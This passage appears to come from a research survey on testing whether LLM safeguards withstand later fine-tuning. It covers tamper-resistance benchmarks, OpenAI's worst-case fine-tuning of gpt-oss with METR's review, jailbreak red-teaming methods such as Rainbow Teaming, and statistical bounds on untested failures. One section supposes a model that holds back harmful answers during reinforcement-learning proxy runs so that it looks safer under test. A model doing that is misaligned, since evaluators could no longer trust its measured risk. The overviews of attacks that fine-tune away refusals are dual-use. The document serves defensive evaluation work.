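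where $H$ is harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and $j$ runs over the 40 trials. The condition matters because a search for harmfulness alone can end with a broken model that agrees to everything. Without it, the search found a full fine-tuning run that cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack within this limit raised harmfulness above 0.74. Smaller searches found that two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were no harder to attack. Among the defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

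In the most useful experiment for choosing proxies, Hossain and colleagues compared a weak attack with a strong one. The weak attack, which served as the proxy, ran for at most 64 steps on data that were 2% harmful. They searched for the defence settings that worked best against the strongest version of this attack, then searched again for attacks on the resulting models. Without a defence, the weak attack raised the harmfulness of both Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B to 0.56. The Booster defence with tuned settings cut this to 0.07 for Qwen but only to 0.41 for Llama. Defences tuned on the weak attack did little against the strong LoRA attack, which left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher for every defence and setting they tried.

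A search like this explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences hold for several hundred. Developers can close part of that gap by putting as much effort into their own attacks as into tuning the defence. The highest of 40 noisy scores somewhat overestimates how well a single setting does on average, but an attacker can search too. The benchmark's main experiments cover models of up to 8 billion weights and defences based on refusal, so they don't show how well filtering pretraining data would work.

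### Scoring the whole run

A different benchmark tries to measure how long a safeguard holds. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, attack a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each point they multiply safety $S(t)$, the error rate on hazardous biology questions, by capability $C(t)$, the average accuracy on three general tests. They call the area under the resulting curve the tamper resistance integral. The published scores correspond to its average over the run:

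$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and an attack lowers the safety of each from 0.75 to 0.30. If safety drops after 400 steps in the first model and after 50 in the second, they score 0.40 and 0.21. A test at step 500 would find no difference between them, although the attack on the first model took eight times as much training to succeed.

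Of the eleven models, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, scored highest at 0.358. The best defended model used latent adversarial training and scored 0.321, while an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. This difference of 0.005 means little, because the researchers used only 100 questions per benchmark and the defended model was built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. TAR came last at about 0.15. Over the run, it averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability.

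The TAR model's 91.7% error rate is worse than guessing, which would give about 75% on questions with four options. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its "safety" score therefore partly measures broken output, and the low capability score is the only sign of this here.

Multiplying safety by capability also penalises a defence when an attack breaks the model, which not every developer would want. If an attack leaves a model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1, the product is only 0.09. Under the TamperBench rule, the same attack doesn't count, because the model has lost too much capability. Self-destruction defences such as CTRAP are designed to cause this loss. The TamperBench rule seems better for judging protection against attackers, but the product makes more sense for training by customers, who need a model that is still both safe and useful afterwards.

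The integral also depends on how much hazardous knowledge a model starts with. A small model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score without any safeguard. To judge a defence, a developer should compare the defended model with the same model before the defence was added. It would also help to report the step at which the model first becomes both harmful and capable, since an attacker can stop there and keep that checkpoint.

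### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers have also used simulated fine-tuning to decide whether to release a model. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

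The researchers did not expect the model's refusals to survive further training. A short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, with little loss of capability. The property that had to survive was therefore a limit on ability. Even after a determined effort to train it past that limit, the model should stay below the level that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

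The framework also determined the choice of environments. It tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High level and a little extra fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. For each of the other two, they built one training environment to raise the relevant skills as much as possible. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

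In the biology environment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to browse the web while working on specialist questions. They added a synthetic dataset about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because early tests had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at this task. In the cybersecurity environment, the model practiced on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. It had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites with published solutions. They set aside the professional-level challenges and a set of simulated computer networks for testing.

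Biology training raised the model's scores on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. The trained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests, and it scored one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the trained model did about as well as o3. It usually scored highest among open models, but by a small margin.

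Cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated network without hints. The model had not refused these tasks before, so training could not raise scores by removing refusals. The model did not use the browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early, which the original training had already targeted. Supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions didn't help either.

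OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. This is better evidence than a test of the released model alone, and training toward the worst outcome is a sensible use of two expensive environments. But generalizing from two runs to all attackers assumes that OpenAI's methods were close to the best available. If they were, most other training would produce a weaker model, so OpenAI would not need to simulate that training.

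Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short. Their datasets were small, and other researchers had got better results by letting several agents divide up the work. They also did not continue pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, although an attacker might. One comparison suggests that such pretraining would not bring quick gains. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, so the two results don't conflict.

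The conclusion may also become outdated, because anyone who downloaded the weights in August 2025 can still train them with newer methods and data. A pass at release shows what a strong attacker could do at the time. Only repeating the test can show whether the conclusion still holds.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the plan. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The review covered the method, not whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account.

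OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. Of the six urgent ones, METR considered five implemented and one partly addressed. The process led to the synthetic protocol data, a clearer description of the attacker, and separate results for a model that had only lost its refusals, which help show how much of a rise in scores comes from new skills.

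METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find errors in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. If a model's status could depend on ProtocolQA, a flaw in that test could change the conclusion. An early version overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI implemented only two of the six suggested extra tests.

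In the unresolved recommendation, METR asked for OpenAI's threshold, which corresponds to $s$, the lowest acceptable level of safety, in the general problem. OpenAI answered that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and described its decision as holistic, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI trained and tested the model, but not whether a slightly higher score would have stopped the release. Publishing the threshold before the first proxy run would let them check this, and would also make it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the results.

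The review also left out some plausible later training. For example, METR was not asked to consider a well-funded biology company that retrains the model for its own research and then releases the new weights. An attacker who started from those weights would need far less money and skill than the company did.

### Models that reason about their own training

All these tests assume that a model responds to a simulated run as it would to the real one. This could fail if a model reasoned about how its actions during training would change it, and acted to protect its current goals. It might protect goals that its developers want, but it could also protect bad ones.

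In a proxy run that uses supervised fine-tuning, the data fix the answers the model is trained on, but in one that uses reinforcement learning, the model can affect the result by what it tries. Suppose a reinforcement learning run samples 16,000 answers and rewards harmful ones. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, there will be about 16 to reinforce. If it gives one only once in a million attempts, there will probably be none to reinforce, and the safeguard will pass the test.

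A model that avoided harmful answers in every such run would have real protection against that kind of training. But if it avoided them only when the run looked like a safety test, or only when it believed its developer was in charge, the proxy runs would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a stranger's training. The error could be worse in a test of dangerous abilities like OpenAI's, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. A model that held back would make the worst case look milder than it is.

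As a precaution, developers can pair each reinforcement learning proxy with a supervised run on examples of the same behavior. If only the supervised run breaks the safeguard, the model may have avoided the answers that reinforcement learning would have rewarded, though reinforcement learning can also disturb the safeguard less even when the model isn't avoiding those answers. Developers can also make some proxy runs look like a customer's job, with realistic data and no sign of a test. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about training, as long as they don't penalize the remarks, because a penalty could teach the model to leave them out.

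## What red teaming shows about coverage

A finished jailbreak takes seconds to try, so red teams have tested the same models with thousands of them. Nobody has comparable data for fine-tuning. Jailbreak results are therefore the best evidence on how the failures testers find relate to the ones they miss. They help a developer choose proxy environments only to the extent that prompts and training runs break safeguards in related ways.

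### A bound from one side

Let $H(a)$ measure how badly a model behaves under attack $a$. A red team tries attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of everything an attacker could do. Then

$$\max_{i} H(a_i)\ \le\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} H(a).$$

The red team can measure only the left side. A high value proves that the model is unsafe, but a low value can mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor. The red team cannot try every attack, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ prompts of twenty tokens.

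Red teams often report only the success rate of their best attack, which understates what they have found. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also reporting union coverage, the share of harmful requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 50 of 100 requests, their union coverage can be anything from 50% to 100%. Similarly, two proxy runs that each restore half of a model's hazardous answers could restore the same half or, together, all of them.

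### Estimating the failures nobody has found

To estimate the right side, a developer has to assume something about how untried attacks relate to the ones already tried. The simplest assumption is that both come from the same distribution. Software testing then resembles a survey of species in a rainforest, as Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, pointed out. The species that a survey has seen only once or twice contain most of the information about those it has missed. If $f_1$ species appear exactly once in $n$ samples, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample is a new species is

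$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs, on an image-processing library for a week and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

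The number of missing species is harder to estimate. A standard formula adds about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the species already found, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 24 hours the fuzzer had found roughly 5,100 paths, and the formula predicted about 107 more. By the end of the week it had found nearly 300 more, for a total of 5,392. Many very rare failures can remain even when their combined probability is tiny. Böhme also notes that the estimates cover only inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

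For a release decision, the probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect is more useful than the count. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses the same ratio to bound this probability. The bound is conservative because it treats every defect seen once as still unseen. It also covers defects hidden behind other defects, since a user must get past the other defects to reach them.

A developer could apply this to later training by drawing 40 proxy runs at random and sorting any failures by how the safeguard broke. If three kinds of failure appear exactly once each, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is 3/40, or 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the estimator has extremely high variance (*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, 2025). If no run breaks the safeguard, the estimate is zero, but a failure rate as high as 7% is still compatible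 with 40 clean runs at 95% confidence.

Two red teams working separately can make another estimate from the overlap between their lists. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ failures, with $m$ in common, the Chapman estimate of the total is

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

If one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the formula gives an estimate of about 30 in total, of which the teams have found 25. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Two teams that have read the same papers will overlap more than chance would predict, so the estimate will be too low. The estimate can also be too high if the lists overlap less than chance would predict. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a study that counted links between texts by label and by name. Authors usually used one or the other, so the lists overlapped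 little and the estimated total was too high.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass or fail verdict discards information, since a prompt that fails 99 times may work on the hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each prompt draws the unwanted answer. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They convert $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds should follow a straight line,

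$$\psi_n\approx\alpha+\beta\log n,$$

which they fit to the ten highest scores in a small test and then extend.

Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about 1.7% of the time, even though a test with 100 prompts would have found almost no successes.

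Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how effective the most effective prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts were requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. The researchers assumed that attackers don't adapt and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

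For fine-tuning, the safety metric after each proxy run could replace $p$, so a run that nearly breaks the safeguard would count as a warning. But the ten worst of 40 runs are a quarter of the sample, too many to describe the extreme cases. Small samples can also create misleading trends. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that repeated jailbreak attempts do not follow the fixed power law reported in earlier work, and that part of the reported pattern may come from using too few test prompts.

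A simpler check is the discovery curve in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which shows the share of harmful goals a red team has reached after each additional strategy. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the search is incomplete, but a flat curve means only that this search has stopped reaching new goals.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

None of these estimates covers an attack of a different kind. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much one kind of attack reveals about another. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints with each method. They also included a TAR model that its developers had released, for a total of 65 models.

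The researchers attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and two of those used gradients to choose the words. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two shifted its internal activations, and one deleted the least important 15% of its weights. The last three were LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers. All fine-tuning reportedly took at most 16 steps, but the paper's list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.

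The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions for the best checkpoint of each of five methods. ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
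| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A red team that used only prompts would have judged circuit breaking and RepNoise to be as robust as TAR. But only TAR withstood tampering, and its model could barely write fluently. One of the attacks that defeated the other methods, a single training step on 64 excerpts from biology papers chosen as non-hazardous, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

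### Three components

Che and colleagues built a matrix with a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 attacks. Each entry is how much the attack raised the model's accuracy. If all the attacks exploited the same weakness, their effects would rise and fall together from model to model, and a single number per model would be enough to reconstruct its row.

Principal component analysis measures how close a matrix comes to this. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per attack. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. Mathematically, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the columns, and component $k$ explains a share $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ of the variation, where the $\lambda_j$ are the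 eigenvalues. For two attacks with equal spread and correlation $r\ge0$, the first component explains

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

of the variation, which is half if the attacks are unrelated and 95% if $r=0.9$.

In an analysis that gave more weight to models whose unlearning had worked well, three components explained 89% of the variation in the full matrix. The first separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from the other nine. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by repeatedly merging the most closely correlated ones, benign fine-tuning and weight deletion ended up with the prompt attacks that use no gradients. LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on activations. This fits TAR's uneven resistance to LoRA and suggests that a proxy set needs both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

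The result is encouraging for small proxy sets, since the eleven attacks carried little more information than three well-chosen measurements would. But the 89% figure depends on which attacks are in the matrix. Correlations among the prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the eleven columns were nearly copies. Principal components also describe common variation, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose an attack breaks one model's safeguard and raises its accuracy by 40 points, but has no effect on the other 64 models. Its standard deviation would be only 5 points, so the analysis would almost ignore it.

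Tests on a wider range of models have found similarly uneven results. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on 10 models and found that even newer, broadly robust models had narrow but severe blind spots. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message with no further search succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack that rarely works on one version will rarely work on the next. Models differ less in which tampering attack harms them most. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the same attack did the most damage to 14 of 21 models.

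### Fine-tuning as a stress test

Che and colleagues use fine-tuning attacks to estimate how much damage unknown prompts could do. Someone who can change a model's weights can do more than someone who can only prompt it, so this estimate might err on the high side. The stronger of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the researchers who designed the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models.

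This comes closer to an estimate of the right side of the inequality than any list of jailbreaks could, but it is still only an observed pattern, with five exceptions for the secret attack. In a smaller experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning did not generally outperform a proprietary multi-turn attack. Longer fine-tuning might have, but a developer can't know in advance how long is enough.

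Che and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the worst result of any prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested the predictions on models from an unlearning method that the regression had not seen. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was $r=0.77$ using prompt attacks alone and $0.83$ with tampering attacks included. Squaring these gives about 59% and 69% of the variation explained. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of average success, and other prompt attacks were good enough for that purpose. A developer who cares only about the average could therefore use a more uniform set of tests than one who worries about the worst case.

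The results carried over less well to a different test of biology knowledge. Che and colleagues found that most tampering attacks only weakly predicted results on that test after adjusting for how much each model knew. Proxies that work for one safety metric may therefore not work for another.

All 65 models come from one base model, and eight checkpoints from the same training run are far from independent. The attacks also come from one period, and new attacks could add a direction missing from this matrix. No analysis of the existing columns would reveal it.

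### Searching for variety

A search that rewards only success tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to jailbreaks with a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack:

1. The search picks a prompt from one cell and chooses a different cell as the target.
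2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell.
3. The search discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. A judge model compares the answer it draws with the answer to the prompt already in the target cell, and the more harmful prompt keeps the place.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Without the third step, success rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more similar because the search reused the best ones in many cells. The success rate can therefore rise even as coverage shrinks.

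Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of these prompts. The success rate of 300 held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested only for weaknesses the old model had. For fine-tuning, a developer should likewise search for new attacks after every change to the safeguard instead of relying on a fixed list of held-out environments.

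The choice of model to search against also matters. Prompts found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time, but prompts found against the more vulnerable Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. If training runs behave similarly, a developer who picks proxies by attacking an unprotected model will get many that have no effect on a protected one. Attacking the strongest available safeguard should give more useful proxies.

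A grid can represent only the kinds of variety its designers thought of. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and lets groups form by similarity of prompt text. But two prompts can differ in wording and still exploit the same weakness. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead, which makes the results easier to interpret but covers a smaller space. In fine-tuning, a dataset's topic is like a prompt's wording, and the way a run breaks the safeguard is like a prompt's strategy.

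### From one example to a class

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from a single example of a new attack, such as one a red team has found. The researchers took one successful jailbreak from each of six strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each, and trained a filter on these to screen incoming prompts. The filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of attacks using modified versions of the strategies by 93.6%. Across both tests, 1.3% of attacks still succeeded with the variations, compared with 12% without them.

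Peng and colleagues call the modified versions out-of-distribution, but all of them belong to the six known strategies. The experiment therefore shows that defences can carry over to modified versions of a known strategy, but it does not test a seventh strategy. How well they carry over depends on the type of defence. Filters based on text patterns did well against the original strategies but clearly worse against the modified ones, probably because they had learned to detect specific wording.

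Protection sometimes extends to other classes of attack too. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. After training on plainly worded harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two families of jailbreaks to the training raised this only to 96.6%, just as three datasets protected unlearning no better than one in the ILU experiments.

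*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) offers the possible explanation that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. The researchers extracted the techniques used in 32 papers on attacks and condensed them into a dictionary of basic ones. They could describe later attacks as combinations of a few techniques from earlier attacks, and training on varied combinations made models more robust to unseen attacks. If they are right, a developer should measure coverage by counting techniques instead of attacks. But a large enough dictionary can describe almost any attack in hindsight. A defence that resists two techniques separately may also fail against both together, as image classifiers did when Tramèr and Boneh combined pixel noise with rotations.

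*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a way to count attacks that share techniques. It measures the similarity of two attacks by the share of their techniques that they have in common, leaving out any that every attack uses. For $k$ equally weighted attacks whose similarity is $\rho$ for every pair, the effective number of attacks is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Twenty attacks count as 1.9 attacks if their similarity is 0.5, and as 6.9 if it is 0.1. A developer could describe fine-tuning runs in the same way, by their data, trainable weights, learning-rate schedule and any preparatory stage. The first TAR test set would then have counted as considerably fewer than 28 attacks, because 20 of the 28 used the same dataset.

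Some training attacks fit the recombination idea. The two-stage attack that broke early versions of TAR combined two ordinary ingredients, harmless text and hazardous text. But Rosati and colleagues rescaled attention weights before fine-tuning, which ordinary training recipes don't do, so a dictionary built from those recipes would have missed their attack.

### Moving from prompts to training runs

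Two thousand rounds of quality-diversity search would take too much compute with long fine-tuning runs, but perhaps not with short ones. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, some fine-tuning attacks needed only one to 16 passes through the model in each direction, while the gradient-based prompt attacks needed thousands of forward passes. A developer could use very short runs to search for varied attacks and reserve long runs for the most promising candidates. This search would miss attacks that start to work only after hundreds of steps.

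Prompt attacks may also help identify safeguards that customers could accidentally damage through fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning clustered with the simpler prompt attacks, so a safeguard that fails against those prompts may also fail after ordinary training. This evidence comes from one fine-tuning recipe, 50 LoRA steps on Wikipedia text, applied to versions of one model. Resistance to prompt attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to harmful fine-tuning, as the results for circuit breaking and RepNoise show.

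Unlike a prompt, a training run changes the model. An attacker can save a partly broken model, try several ways of training it further and build on the best result, so an attack that fails in testing may still be a useful first stage. The order of the runs can also matter, so a list of techniques does not fully describe their combination. A developer who adapts quality-diversity search to fine-tuning should therefore start some runs from the checkpoints of earlier ones.

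Rapid response works only while the developer controls the model, which rules out open weights. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect successful attacks, update the filter and tolerate a few failures in the meantime. A company that hosts a fine-tuning service can do something similar by testing each customer's model and adding to its proxy set any run that breaks the safeguard.

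## How many environments to use, and which

A developer who adds every run that breaks the safeguard will soon have too many proxies to run in the available computing time. If the developer draws the test environments at random, they can use statistics to work out how many a test needs. Choosing the training environments is harder, and the useful ideas come from optimization and software testing.

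### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard would fail in a fraction $p$ of future environments, meaning that $S(T(\theta))<s$ there. It survives one random draw with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^N$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

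$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}$$

With any higher failure rate, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Draws, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a safeguard passes in all $N$ randomly drawn environments, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/N$ when $N$ is above about 30. Five passes with no failures are compatible with a safeguard that fails in almost half of all future environments, even though that result would look respectable in a paper.

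A test with some failures also gives a bound on the failure rate. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) sets the bound at the largest failure rate that would still produce $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ draws with probability at least 5%. With 59 draws, one failure raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%. A developer who wants to allow one failure and keep the bound below 5% needs 93 draws.

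The same arithmetic applies to the number of prompts used to test the model from each run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts, a benchmark of 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time. More prompts make the safety metric more precise for one fine-tuned model, but they do not add environments. A developer who makes 59 runs and tests each resulting model on 313 prompts has more than 18,000 answers but only 59 samples from the distribution of later trainings.

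### Where the bound does not apply

The formula needs independent draws from the distribution of future training. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, point out that in guarantees of this sort the probability distribution has a double role, since it both generates the samples and measures how much the failures matter. Fifty-nine passes on draws from a proxy distribution therefore limit the failure rate under that proxy distribution. If 20% of real future training lies outside its support, and the safeguard might fail in all of it, the bound on the overall failure rate goes from 5% to

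$$0.8\times5\%+20\%=24\%,$$

and this still assumes that the other 80% follows the proxy distribution.

Hand-picked environments are not random draws from a distribution, so passing all of them does not put a statistical bound on the failure rate. TAR's corrected test set had 26 attacks, which the researchers chose, many of them as variations on one another. A perfect score on these attacks would not show that the failure rate is below 11%, as it would for 26 random draws. Repeating one environment with 59 random seeds does not help either, because it still samples only one environment.

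The bound also fails for environments that the developer has trained on. A model trained until it survives five environments will pass those five, whatever its failure rate elsewhere. Less obviously, the bound fails when a developer tests several candidate safeguards on the same environments and releases the one with the best score. Suppose 20 candidates would each fail in 30% of future environments, independently of one another. Each candidate passes all five tests with probability $0.7^5\approx17\%$, so the chance that at least one does is about 97%.

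The failure rate is the wrong measure against an adversary, who needs to find only one failure. If the true rate is exactly at the bound, an attacker who makes $N$ random attempts from the same distribution has a 95% chance of finding a failure, because the equation above set the developer's chance of missing every failure at 5%. Attackers can also do better than random attempts. For one attack in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), ten settings chosen on separate validation data recovered on average 85% of the success rate of a full search, while twenty random settings recovered 60%.

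### The scenario approach

The zero-failure bound covers only environments that played no part in safety training. For some problems, there is also a guarantee for a model trained on its sampled environments. In robust optimization, engineers look for the best design that satisfies a constraint under every possible condition, such as a bridge that must stand in any wind. There may be infinitely many conditions, so under the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi analyzed, the engineer draws $N$ of them at random, finds the best design that satisfies the constraint under those, and asks how often it will fail under a new one. For a safety property, the design is the set of weights $\theta$, each later training $T$ adds the constraint $S(T(\theta))\ge s$, and the goal is to keep as much capability as possible.

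The theory applies to convex problems, which are roughly those in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti give the example of drawing the smallest disk that contains $N$ random points in the plane. The design has three variables, two for the disk's center and one for its radius. However many points there are, at most three of them determine the disk, and removing any of the others would not change it. Campi and Garatti call a constraint a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. A convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ support constraints.

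This is enough to limit the failure rate. Take $N+1$ random points, leave out one at random, and draw the smallest disk around the rest. The missing point can fall outside the disk only if it was one of the support points of the full set, and at most three of the $N+1$ points are. The chance is therefore at most $3/(N+1)$. For $d$ variables, the average failure rate is at most

$$\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

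With 1,650 points, the disk misses a new one less than 0.2% of the time on average. Campi and Garatti also give a bound on the chance of an unlucky sample. Let $V$ be the failure rate of the solution, and let $K$ be the number of failures in $N$ independent tests that each fail with probability $\epsilon$. Then

$$\Pr(V>\epsilon)\le\Pr(K<d).$$

With one variable, the right side is $(1-\epsilon)^N$, as in the zero-failure bound. Each further variable increases the number of samples needed by as much as allowing one more failure in an ordinary test. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the engineer needs 59 samples for one variable, 93 for two, 124 for three and 311 for ten.

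A model with seven billion weights has seven billion variables. Even the bound on the average failure rate would require about 140 billion simulated training runs to reach 5%. With 59 runs, that bound is far above 100% and so guarantees nothing. The problem is also not convex. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, notes that the proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. A developer could therefore still use the theory after showing by other means that few environments determine the final weights. But finding the smallest such set without convexity can be a very hard combinatorial problem, according to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), and the set can include environments that the model passes comfortably.

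Safeguards trained on a few environments may still work. Training against six attacks gave TAR some protection against many more. The number of weights probably greatly overestimates how freely safety training can fit its proxies, but nobody can determine the right number from the model.

### Counting the failures that training needed

One way around this is to build the small determining set on purpose. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a loop that works with any training method:

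1. Draw $N$ environments at random and start with an empty training list.
2. Test the current model on every environment that is not on the list.
3. If all of them pass, stop.
4. Otherwise add the one with the worst failure to the list, retrain on the list, and return to step 2.

The guarantee depends on how many environments end up on the list, not on the number of weights in the model. If a developer draws 100 environments and the loop stops after adding five, the failure rate is below about 13% with 95% confidence. Fewer additions give a tighter bound. The developer has to fix the training method in advance, because adjusting it after looking at the other 95 results means learning from those too.

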